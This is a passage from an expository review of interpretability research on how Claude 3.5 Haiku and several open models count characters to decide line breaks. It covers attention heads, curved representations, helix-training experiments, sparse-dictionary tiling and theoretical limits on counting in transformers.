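Gurnee and colleagues argue that the computation must be split across several heads if MLP blocks do not contribute. A head's output is a weighted sum of its transformed inputs, so the curvature the head can produce depends on the curvature those inputs already have. Producing a strongly curved result therefore requires combining the outputs of several heads.

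To measure how well the heads count, the researchers added up their outputs and chose the character count whose probe best matched the sum. These estimates had an R² of 0.93 with the five most important heads in layer 0, and 0.97 with 11 heads from layers 0 and 1. The typical error was about a third smaller with the 11 heads.

Like the heads in layer 0, the layer-1 heads respond to the lengths of the tokens they attend to, but they can also read the count estimates that layer 0 wrote at those positions. These estimates lie on a curve, so a single layer-1 head can write a curve too. The repeated estimates appear to sharpen the representation, and the sharper curve also has stronger ringing.

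### What remains unexplained

The explanation covers attention in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues left out the MLP blocks because attention affects the character-count representation four times as much. By that measure, the MLP blocks still account for about a fifth of the combined effect. They could matter especially for the shape of the curve, since an MLP block can bend a straight line on its own.

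The evidence for the counting algorithm is also less direct than the evidence that the model uses the count. The researchers tested the count subspace by deleting it and replacing its contents. They inferred what individual heads do mainly from their attention patterns, their weights and how closely their outputs match the probes. Deleting one head at a time would show how much the count depends on each head, though other heads might compensate.

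The model also has to estimate the line width, which it appears to do by counting the characters between consecutive newlines. It uses a partly different set of heads for this. The researchers suggest it does so because the current token is itself a newline, so the heads cannot use the previous newline as an attention sink in quite the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several lines. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. In the Gettysburg example, the first two lines have 34 and 40 characters. The longest gives the correct limit of 40, while a simple average gives 37 and would make the model break some lines too early. But if the model used the longest line, one unusually long line, such as an unbroken web address, would make it overestimate the limit from then on, while the effect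 on a moving average would fade. Documents whose line width changes partway through could help distinguish the two methods, but the researchers did not study how the model adapts to them.

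## How a model decides where to break the line

To decide whether to end the line after "called", the model needs the line width and the length of the next word, as well as the count of 42 characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku first compare the character count with the line width to estimate how many characters are left. Much later in the network, the model compares this estimate with the length of the word it expects to write.

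The researchers first saw these steps in an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raise or lower one another's activity on a particular prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the character count and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance from the limit. These distance features combine with features for the expected word to activate features that predict a newline.

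### Line width on the newline tokens

The model stores the width of a line on the newline that ends it. Newlines have their own family of features, each active for a certain range of widths, and the ranges overlap as they do for the character count. The newline is a sensible place to store the width because the line's length is final by then, and any later token can retrieve it by attending to the newline. The researchers had not expected to find the width only there, which is one reason their early probing attempts failed.

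Some features on ordinary tokens also depend on the line width. Of three features active at character counts of roughly 20 to 45, one responds at every line width, one responds more on wide lines and one responds more close to the limit. The dictionary covers many layers, so the last two may reflect what ordinary tokens contain after the model has retrieved the width from a newline.

The heads that measure line width may not be specialised for it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one such head in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a wide range of text. It attends from a newline to the previous newline and computes the width with help from counting heads in the layer before. It also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776, and the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers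 looked at, so removing this head would affect more than line-breaking.

### How a boundary head compares count and width

A boundary head attends from the current token to an earlier newline when the line is nearly full. To find one, the researchers broke attention scores down into pairs of features, an approach that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had introduced shortly before. The query and the key are each roughly a sum over active features, so

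score ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (W_Q f_m) · (W_K g_n)

Here a_m and f_m are the activation and direction of feature m at the current token, and b_n and g_n are the activation and direction of feature n at the newline. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The strongest query feature was for character counts of 35 to 50, and the strongest key feature was for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters.

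Feature pairs give only a coarse picture of the comparison, so Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, matching the 150 they already had for character count. They then multiplied the count probes by the head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K, and measured how similar the results were.

| Where the researchers compared the probes | Best match for character count i | Highest cosine similarity |
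|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Width i | About 0.25 |
| Boundary head | Width slightly above i | Close to 1 |
| Random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, so the two curves lie in largely separate directions in the residual stream. The boundary head's matrices map them into the same few dimensions and rotate one relative to the other, so that count i lines up with width i + ε, where ε is a small offset. This rotation is possible because the values lie on curves rather than on a single axis. The same rotation works for every count, so one head can detect the end of a line at any width.

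Keeping the curves apart in the residual stream probably also helps the head attend to the right tokens. If a width of 50 and a character count of 50 had the same vector, a head that attends to a width of 50 might attend to an ordinary word that ended at character 50 of an earlier line. Because the directions are separate, W_K can extract the width without the count.

The curves also have ripples, so a count matches some distant widths better than it should. The softmax function largely removes this problem because it exaggerates differences between scores. If the right width scores 8 and a false match scores 3, the right one gets about 150 (e^5) times as much attention.

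The QK circuit does this matching independently of what the OV circuit copies. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same mechanism can therefore handle texts whose lines end in a double newline or a vertical bar. The QK circuit would detect that the line is nearly full, and the OV circuit would copy the kind of separator to use.

### Why the model needs several boundary heads

The newline's vector contains the width of an earlier line, but it cannot contain the number of characters left in the current line, because that number changes with every token. A boundary head conveys this number by varying how much attention it gives the newline. The head's output grows and shrinks with that attention and peaks at a certain distance from the limit.

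A single peak leaves the distance ambiguous, because the output is the same at two distances, one on each side. The researchers found that boundary head 0, for example, produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. A head is also imprecise near its peak, where a difference of one character hardly changes the output.

A second head with a different offset solves both problems. Suppose that head A peaks at 11 characters remaining and head B at 5, and that their responses at r characters remaining are

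A(r) = cos(5° × (r − 11)) and B(r) = cos(5° × (r − 5))

| Characters remaining, r | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 17 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Head B's response distinguishes 5 from 17, which head A's does not. It also distinguishes 11 from 12, where head A's response changes by less than 0.004. The offsets and the angle are made up for this example, and a real head's response also depends on the softmax.

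Claude 3.5 Haiku has boundary heads in several layers, usually in sets of about three with similar offsets. In the set that the researchers describe in most detail, the heads' outputs change most over different ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0's range has a gap between 10 and 15. One would expect its peak to fall there, because 11 is midway between 5 and 17. The other two heads both cover the gap.

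To study the combined output, the researchers trained probes for the number of characters remaining, up to 39. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in this representation. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line in this plane, but the three outputs add up to a curve with evenly spaced points. Capturing a similar share for the character count takes six dimensions, probably because the count covers a much wider range. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head could not produce such a curve.

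They tested this plane as they had tested the character-count subspace. Deleting it greatly changed the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the estimate at the last token of the aluminum prompt changed the model's newline prediction. Both tests support the idea that the model uses its estimate of the characters remaining to predict newlines, although the replacement test again used only one prompt.

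### How the model checks whether the next word fits

The boundary heads activate a family of features about a third of the way through the network. These respond to the space left on the line but not to the next word. The researchers compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. The tin and aluminum prompts both have 8 characters left, so these features alone cannot explain why the model continues one line and breaks the other.

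The difference comes from later features that also depend on the next word. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the output is active when the next word would make the line too long. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes "aluminum". The model therefore has to predict the next word before it can output a newline instead.

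Gurnee and colleagues call such features break predictors. They also found break suppressors, which are active when the next word only just fits and make a newline less likely. There are many features of each kind, and some also lower the scores of long words in general. This is useful because the predicted next word may be wrong, and any word that stays on the line must be short enough to fit.

To find out how the model could combine the two lengths, the researchers averaged its activations about 90% of the way through the network. They took separate averages for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in subspaces at nearly right angles, and neither curves much. A range of 15 values may be too small to require strong curvature.

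This arrangement makes the comparison simple. As an idealisation, suppose that both quantities lie on straight lines. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The model represents r characters remaining as r·a and a next token of length l as l·b, and the residual stream contains their sum. Reading it along the direction a − b gives

(a − b) · (r·a + l·b) = r − l

because a · a and b · b are 1 and a · b is 0. The next token fits if the result is zero or more, and the line should break if it is negative. (The paper gives r − l ≥ 0 as the condition for a break, but by its own definitions this is the condition for the token to fit.) The following examples count the space before each word:

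| Next token | Line width | Characters remaining, r | Token length, l | r − l | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin | 50 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Fits |
| aluminum | 50 | 8 | 9 | −1 | Newline |
| aluminum | 51 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Just fits |

A flat boundary separates the combinations of characters remaining and token length that fit on the line from those that need a newline. This would not work if both quantities used the same direction, because only their sum would be available. With 8 characters remaining and a 9-character token, the sum would be 17, the same as with 13 remaining and a 4-character token, but only the first pair needs a newline. The directions do not have to be exactly at right angles for a flat boundary to exist, but right angles let the model read each quantity without interference from the other.

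The earlier comparison of count and width is harder because the two numbers are at different tokens. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so the boundary heads need the numbers to be represented as curves they can rotate. By the last step, both numbers are in the residual stream of the same token, where the model can add one and subtract the other.

The researchers built a flat boundary from the averages, using only three dimensions, and applied it to real text. It predicted where newlines belonged with an AUC of 0.91. Given one position that should have a newline after it and one that should not, the boundary ranks the two correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others occur because the model does not always predict the next word correctly. The AUC is not the share of correct decisions, though. Most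 positions should not have a newline after them, so the boundary could still produce a fair number of false alarms.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than that for the estimate of characters remaining. A flat boundary fitted to activations is a kind of probe, so it does not show that the model uses that boundary to get the answer. The attribution graph supports the account by linking a boundary feature and a feature for the expected word to the break predictor, but it covers only one prompt. A more direct test would be to change the model's representation of the expected word's length without changing the word.

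### The model considers its most likely word

A model could also weigh every word that might come next. Suppose the line had 8 characters left, and the next word had a 60% probability of being "tin" and a 40% probability of being "aluminum". An ideal predictor would keep 60% on "tin" and give the other 40% to the newline.

The model appears to decide whether to break the line mainly from the length of the most likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same prompt without newlines. If the model moved probability to the newline only from words that were too long to fit, the words that fit would have the same probabilities in both cases. The two sets of predictions were quite different, so the model does not seem to work this way. The features that lower the scores of all long words may partly make up for its reliance on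 the most likely word.

The number of unused characters is also useful after the line ends. In the aluminum example, the line stops 8 characters short of the limit. A 7-letter word and the space before it would have fit, so the next word must have at least 8 letters. "Aluminum" has 8, while "tin" is too short. The researchers found a family of features for the space left unused on the previous line, which would help the model predict the first word of the new line.

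### Inserted strings that disrupt the count

If this account is right, text that makes the counting heads miscount should also disrupt the line breaks. The researchers found that some of these heads, which attend from one newline to the previous newline in ordinary text, attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes. A line in such a listing can begin with "@@", line numbers and another "@@", followed by some of the code, so it may make sense to start counting after the marker.

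They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. As they had predicted, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

To test how specific this effect was, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same places, half of them a repeated character. With the original prompt, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few changed it much more, including "@@", ">>", two closing braces, two vertical bars and two backticks. Almost all of these are common in code or as separators. Strings that the heads attended to more also tended to change the newline's probability more.

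The reason counting from "@@" should make a newline less likely is not obvious. If the model measured an earlier line from "@@" instead of from the line's start, it would underestimate the width limit, which should make it break sooner. One possible explanation is that boundary heads respond only when the width is slightly above the count. A width of 20 is far below a count of 42, so none of them would respond strongly, and the model would receive no signal that the line was nearly full.

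The experiment is good evidence that the heads matter, because the researchers chose "@@" from the heads' behaviour before they knew what it would do to the output. But misdirected attention may not cause the whole effect. Code-like strings may also make the model less sure that it is reading wrapped prose, which could lower the newline's probability even if the count were correct. The correlation does not rule this out, since the same strings could both misdirect the heads and make the model less sure. Researchers could test this by inserting "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values. If the newline prediction recovered, the misdirected attention would be responsible.

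Another result is harder to explain by a change in the apparent type of document. When the researchers asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter, inserting "@@" into one of them misled it, whichever option came first. But when the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model correctly chose the other text. This suggests that the model was measuring the text containing "@@" only from "@@" onwards.

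### Longer words and uncertain limits

The comparison of r and l uses the length of the next token, but the whole word has to fit on the line. "Interpretability" is two tokens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "interpret" and "ability". With the space before it, the first token takes 10 characters and the whole word takes 17, so if 12 characters are left, only the first token fits. The model must therefore have some way of looking beyond the next token, but Gurnee and colleagues say they could not see how it does this.

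Punctuation causes the same difficulty. The words "also called aluminum" could end a sentence, in which case "aluminum" would take 10 characters, including a space and the full stop, instead of 9.

A capital letter can involve an extra token too. The model's vocabulary includes markers that take up no characters but capitalise the next word, and a marker has to stay next to its word. Before "Aluminum", the next token would be such a marker. Its length is zero, so it would always fit if the model compared only the next token's length with the remaining space. Some break predictors are also active on these markers when the following word would exceed the limit, so the model can take that word's length into account in at least some cases.

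The limit itself is often uncertain as well. The two lines before the last one in the aluminum prompt have 49 and 47 characters. The words that came next, "the" and "element", did not fit on those lines, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. With a limit of 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit. The 0.79 probability for the newline may partly reflect this uncertainty, but it could also reflect uncertainty about the next word or errors in the count. The researchers left open how the model handles uncertainty in its counts, how it chooses when several likely words have different lengths, and how it treats special cases such as footnote commands in LaTeX and links in Markdown.

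## Tests in other models, and the choice between features and curves

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it, but they can test whether open models count characters in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues made a start by sharing attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

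The first replication began with a January draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, in which Sinii (2026) plotted the count curve of Llama 3.1 8B. The draft mentions a result contrary to Anthropic's but has only placeholder text where the result should be. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky published the finished report, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a month later. It covers five model families and does describe differences. Both are unrefereed web reports.

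### Size alone does not explain newline skill

Sinii and Balagansky wrapped their documents at 150 characters. At the places where a line should end, they counted how often a model's top prediction contained a newline.

| Models | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Small to XL | 12.3% to 19.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and larger | 60.7% to 67.8% |
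| Gemma 3 | 63.9% to 75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |

Within the Pythia and Qwen3 families, the smallest models do much worse. But Pythia 410M beats GPT-2 XL by 44 percentage points with less than a third of its parameters. The researchers suggest that training data explains the gap. This is plausible, since Pythia's training text includes court opinions, emails and code, which often have lines of fixed width, while GPT-2 learned from web pages. However, Pythia and GPT-2 also differ in other ways, such as how they encode position, and nobody has trained the same model on both kinds of text to check.

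The accuracy figures are also an imperfect measure of counting. The test ignores places where a line should continue, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%. A model that counted perfectly would still lose points when it predicted the wrong next word.

### A simpler curve, deeper in the network

Sinii and Balagansky trained a linear probe on each layer of seven models to predict the character count. In each model, they took the layer where the probe did best, averaged the activations for each count, and measured how much of the variation among the averages fits into three dimensions.

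| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |

The main difference from the original result is that the best layer was never one of the first two, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku a probe after layer 1 already reached an R² of 0.985. This difference in depth may be smaller than it looks, because neighbouring counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku also became easier to tell apart over the first four layers.

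The open models also seem to count less precisely. If counts are spread evenly over a 150-character line, the R² values correspond to typical errors of about 16 characters in Gemma 2 9B and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about five in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Sinii and Balagansky conclude that strong and weak families differ in how well they represent the count. This fits GPT-2, which has the worst probe result and the worst accuracy, but it doesn't fit all the models. The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, which predicts newlines far more accurately. It did poorly on Gemma 3 4B, although the Gemma 3 models are good at line-breaking. Either the smaller Pythia model fails at a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width, or the probe is a poor measure of how well these models represent the count.

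Using a single line width makes the probes harder to interpret. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, a token at character 110 always has 40 left, so a probe for the count could instead be detecting the characters remaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents these two quantities separately, and the characters remaining appear deeper in the network. The late peaks in the two Gemma models could therefore reflect the distance to the limit. Repeating the test with several line widths would distinguish the two explanations.

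The shape is similar to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but simpler. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the averages turn steadily in the plane of the first two principal components, with at least 97% of steps in the same direction. The figure is 80% for Gemma 2 9B and only 58% for GPT-2. The remaining components are less regular than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the count needs six dimensions.

In the three stronger models, a full turn of what the researchers call a helix would take about 155 characters. The lines have at most 150, so the helix makes roughly one turn. In the helix for ordinary numbers, by contrast, a circle with a period of 10 goes round many times between 0 and 99.

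*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, by a separate group, reports nearly the same curve in Llama 3.1 8B. The count is most readable at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three dimensions hold 96.8% of the variation among the averages. Two of them turn with the count and the third rises almost steadily. Deleting these three dimensions made line-breaking much worse, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. This is better evidence that an open model uses its count than the web report provides, since that report contains no interventions.

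### Training a model towards an ideal helix

In the same study, the researchers then trained the model to have a cleaner version of the shape and checked whether its line breaks improved. Interpretability research usually describes shapes in a model that has already been trained.

Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B placed its newlines an average of 13.5 characters from the right spot, across widths of up to 300 characters. Most errors were small, but some newlines came 40 to 100 characters early. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter, or LoRA) in layers 0 to 5, using 1,600 documents with widths from 20 to 150 characters. For comparison, they trained an identical adapter in the ordinary way, to predict the next token.

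The helix training ignored the model's predictions altogether. Three probes read a position from the activations at layer 5, and the target for count v was

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

after scaling and rotation to match the model's own curve. The training minimised

average over v of |m_v − t_v|² / r² + (σ/σ₀ − 0.5)²

where m_v is the average reading for tokens with count v, t_v is the target, r is the size of the original curve, σ is the scatter of tokens around their averages and σ₀ is the scatter before training. The first term moves the averages onto the helix, and the second aims to halve the scatter.

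Helix training reduced the error to 7.3 characters, and ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. Most of the difference came from passages with few earlier lines to learn the width from. With five or more earlier lines, the two models' errors were within about 0.4 characters of each other. Helix training never rewarded the model for a correct newline, so improving the early representation of the count was enough to improve behaviour that depends on it.

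As a side effect, it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary training hardly changed either score.

### How much the helix itself contributes

The improvement could come from the helical shape or simply from training the model to represent the count more clearly. The researchers tried other targets to tell these explanations apart.

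| Training target | Error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct next token | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by one probe | 7.9 |
| Circle, without the rising third dimension | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the three main dimensions of the averages | 13.2 |

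The helix did best among the targets that don't use the output, but training one probe to read the right count gave about 90% as much improvement. The comparison may also favour the helix, because the researchers chose the training settings for it and reused them for most of the other targets. These settings can matter a lot. When the target was the model's own curve in its three main dimensions, the error was 9.6 characters, but enlarging the curve further lowered the error to 7.8.

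The helix's shape is even less able to explain the results of ordinary training, which produced the best line breaks but left the helix nearly unchanged. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the probe readings before training, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after helix training. If better line breaks depended on a neater helix, the model should have had the lowest error after helix training.

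The researchers also copied the three helix coordinates from each trained model into the original one. This lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, whichever model they copied from. Copying the whole layer-5 vector from the helix-trained model necessarily gave the full improvement, because the added weights act only up to that layer. Copying the 64 directions that had changed most gave no improvement, and copying 1,024 of the 4,096 directions gave only about two thirds of the full improvement. Helix training therefore changed much more than the three coordinates it targeted.

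Deleting the helix coordinates from the original model had little effect at widths within the training range but did more harm at larger widths. Deleting the three main dimensions of the averages, by contrast, had a large effect. The two tests remove different directions, which may explain the different results. A probe's direction is the one that best predicts the count despite everything else in the activations. This need not be the direction in which the activations vary most with the count. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, for instance, deleting the probe's direction leaves about 95% of the other's length. The helix probes may therefore predict the count well without covering the directions that later layers use.

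These results support the claim that the model uses a count near layer 5, but they give little reason to think that it relies on the ideal helix. They also don't show that a straight line would be enough. Training one probe to give evenly spaced readings does not flatten the curve in other dimensions, so later attention heads could still rotate it. A stronger test would remove the curvature while keeping the count equally readable, then check whether the model can still compare the count with the width.

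The ideal helix describes the curve poorly beyond 150 characters. For counts from 20 to 300, it accounts for only 18% of the variation in the original model's readings, because the curve does not make a second turn in those three dimensions.

The study's other task gives the shape a larger role. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the month that comes up to 95 months after a given one, and it was right 36.3% of the time. Training the starting month and the number of months towards ideal circles raised this to 73.3%, compared with 60.5% for points on a line and 45.9% for direct regression. Ordinary training reached 71.9%. (These are the best versions of the circle training and the ordinary training. When the researchers chose the settings on a separate range of questions, both reached 62.8%.)

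Again, copying the trained circles into the original model did almost nothing. Copying 16 other directions, which mainly held the sum of the two numbers, gave most of the improvement. Cleaner inputs had apparently led the model to compute a cleaner sum outside the circles. Something similar could explain the line-breaking result, though the researchers did not identify what the changed directions hold in that case.

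### Two descriptions of the same activations

Researchers can describe a count using either features or a curve, whether that curve is the ideal helix or another one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ten character-count features closely reconstruct the curve, and a point on the curve determines how active each feature is. They can therefore describe the same vector as two active features or as one position on the curve.

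A boundary head's behaviour is simpler to describe with curves than with features. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the line width, the description is a table of 100 interactions, whereas with two curves it is one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of the feature description a "complexity tax". In their view, a table of features would be accurate but needlessly complicated if it missed an existing curve. The curve also let them predict the additional boundary heads.

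The argument for features is that a dictionary can find them without researchers specifying what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress with one-dimensional probes until they used features to identify which quantities to look for and where. For a quantity such as a count, a researcher can then average the activations at each value and draw the curve. This takes a lot of time and works only for variables that someone can measure. The concepts that lead the model to "aluminum" have no obvious scale, and Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for that part of the computation.

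A curve also depends on the researcher's choices. Like a probe, an average taken at each character count may reflect a quantity that is merely correlated with the count, so researchers need an intervention to show that the curve affects the model's behaviour. For most of the open models, no one has reported such a test.

Gurnee and colleagues want methods that find curves automatically. Engels and colleagues took a step toward this by grouping similar features. For now, features are the better tool for finding a mechanism, though a curve often explains it better.

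### Whether dictionaries waste features on curves

The number of features on a curve depends partly on the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worry in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that a large dictionary could keep dividing common curves into shorter pieces while missing rarer concepts.

Small dictionaries were trained to rebuild points on a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each feature covered a shorter arc and the training loss fell slightly. The loss fell because it includes a penalty that keeps few features active, and this penalty grows with the sum of the activations. To rebuild a point midway between two neighbouring features exactly, the activations have to add up to 1.41 with four evenly spaced features, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Adding features therefore reduces the penalty, but soon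 by very little.

Whether this tiling crowds out other concepts depends on two rates. Suppose the ith most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n features reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. A dictionary with N features in total does best when it divides them to minimise the average loss. Michaud and colleagues show that if β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that get at least one feature grows as

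N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a curve and every other concept needed a single feature. A dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts, because most of the remaining features went to the curve.

The same paper contains a good argument against the worry. On the circle, all points are equally far from the centre, but real features also vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, which they consider more realistic, their dictionaries stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They also examined published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and did not find the large share of nearly identical features that heavy tiling would produce. They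 leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem, and say they do not know how a rippled curve would affect it.

Character counts lie on such a curve, and the results from Claude 3.5 Haiku are fairly reassuring about runaway tiling, in which a larger dictionary covers the curve with many more features, each with a narrower range. Two features for each of the six dimensions would make 12, and Gurnee and colleagues found ten. These features do tile the curve, because each is active over one range of counts rather than along an axis, but the ranges are wide. Dictionaries of different sizes also had very similar sets of count features.

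Some features did split by line width, such as those that respond more on wide lines or near the limit. Such splitting could require many features, since covering ten ranges of counts at each of ten ranges of widths would take 100. The evidence also comes from only one family of features in one model, so other curves could still be heavily tiled with features.

### Automatic labels for counting features

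The dictionaries for open models contain similar count features. Sinii and Balagansky found one in Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near character 62 and one in Gemma 2 9B that peaks near character 69. In both models, the 20 features that vary most with the count have peaks that span almost the whole line, and a selection of count features captures most of the curve.

Public dictionaries usually come with automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading passages that activate each feature. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that the labels for count features often sound plausible but fail to describe what the features do, though it gives no figure for how often. This is probably because passages that activate a feature near character 62 need not share a word or topic.

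People have the same trouble. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but they couldn't tell from reading examples how the features differed. They found the differences by plotting each feature's activity against the character count on text with known line widths. Dictionary learning can find a counting feature without supervision, but someone still has to suspect that the feature counts before choosing the right plot.

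## How a transformer can count the items in a list

A character count covers every token since the last newline, but to count the apples in a shopping list of any length, a model has to pick out only the apples. Attention is well suited to this, since a head can give matching tokens more weight than others. Adding them up is harder because of how a head combines the tokens it attends to.

### Why an average loses the total

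A head's attention weights always add up to one, so its output is a weighted average. If a head attends equally to three apples with the same vector v, it adds v/3 three times and outputs v. With thirty apples, it adds v/30 thirty times and still outputs v. Averages preserve proportions but not totals, so three apples and one pear give the same result as thirty apples and ten pears.

*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a transformer with neither a position encoding nor a causal mask cannot tell "10" from "1100". In *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues make the same point by writing a sequence out twice, which doubles the correct count without changing the average.

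In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) found this problem in small transformers trained to label each letter in a row of identical letters with its running count, up to 50. Models with rotary encoding or no encoding reached 2% accuracy. Averaging would explain this, because the mask and the rotations change only a head's weights, and any weighted average of identical vectors is the same. Models that added position information to the input vectors reached 100%.

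### A start token as a reference

The standard remedy is to let the head also attend to a token it isn't counting, such as the start token that marks the beginning of the text. Suppose a head gives the same score to the start token and to n matching items, and ignores everything else. The start token then receives a weight of 1/(n + 1). If the head writes a fixed vector u for the start token and nothing for the items, its output is u/(n + 1), which shrinks as the count rises. The newline plays a similar role for the heads that count characters.

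| Matching items, n | Weight on the start token | Drop in weight if there is one more item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0076 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.00038 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000097 |

The drop is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so it is almost 80 times smaller at 100 items than at 10. Numerical precision therefore limits the count. In bfloat16, a common number format with eight significant binary digits, 189 and 190 are the first consecutive counts whose weights round to the same number. Models often compute attention weights at higher precision, but unrelated information in the residual stream could blur the difference at much smaller counts.

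A real head also gives some attention to every other token, because the softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens might contain five apples. If the score for each apple is 5 higher than the score for any other token, each apple gets about 148 times as much attention as any other token, but the other 995 tokens together still get 57% of the total. A difference of 10 reduces their share to below 1%. The difference needed to keep their share this low grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

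### Turning the weight back into a number

The model still has to recover n from 1/(n + 1). Yehudai and colleagues analyse a close variant called CountAttend, in which the last token attends to all copies of itself. If there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c, and an MLP block inverts this to get c. They prove that the width of this MLP must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a model of fixed size cannot use this method to count exactly at every length.

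This result assumes that the model outputs the count as a single number. A language model instead chooses between tokens such as "10" and "11", which removes the need for a wide MLP. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, show that one hidden neuron is enough if the output layer picks from a list of possible counts. For example, if w is the weight on the start token, the model could score each candidate count c by

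score(c) = 2·w_c·w − w_c², where w_c = 1/(c + 1)

This equals w² − (w − w_c)², so the highest score goes to the count whose expected weight is closest to w. Each score is a straight-line function of w, which an output layer can compute directly.

However, the precision problem remains. With this scoring rule, the correct count scores higher than the next one by the square of the drop in weight between them. This lead is 0.000057 at 10 items and 0.0000000094 at 100. To raise that lead to 1, the model would have to multiply its scores by about 17,000 at 10 items and 106 million at 100.

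### When tokens have to share dimensions

Another way to count depends on how many dimensions the model has. Yehudai and colleagues consider a task where the model has to output how many times the last token of a sequence appears in it, such as "a" in "a a b b a c c d a". If there are at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens, each token can have its own direction, at right angles to the rest. A head that attends equally to every token then produces a histogram: 4/9 along the direction for "a", 2/9 for "b", 2/9 for "c" and 1/9 for "d". An MLP block can extract the entry for "a" and multiply it by the sequence length, if that length is available to it.

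With fewer dimensions than tokens, some directions must overlap. If the directions for "a" and "b" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, thirty b's look like three extra a's. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when there are at least twice as many tokens as dimensions, some sequences of length n cause an error that grows at least as fast as √n.

That result applies only to the histogram method. For transformers of any depth, the same paper gives a general bound on the error:

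error ≥ N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

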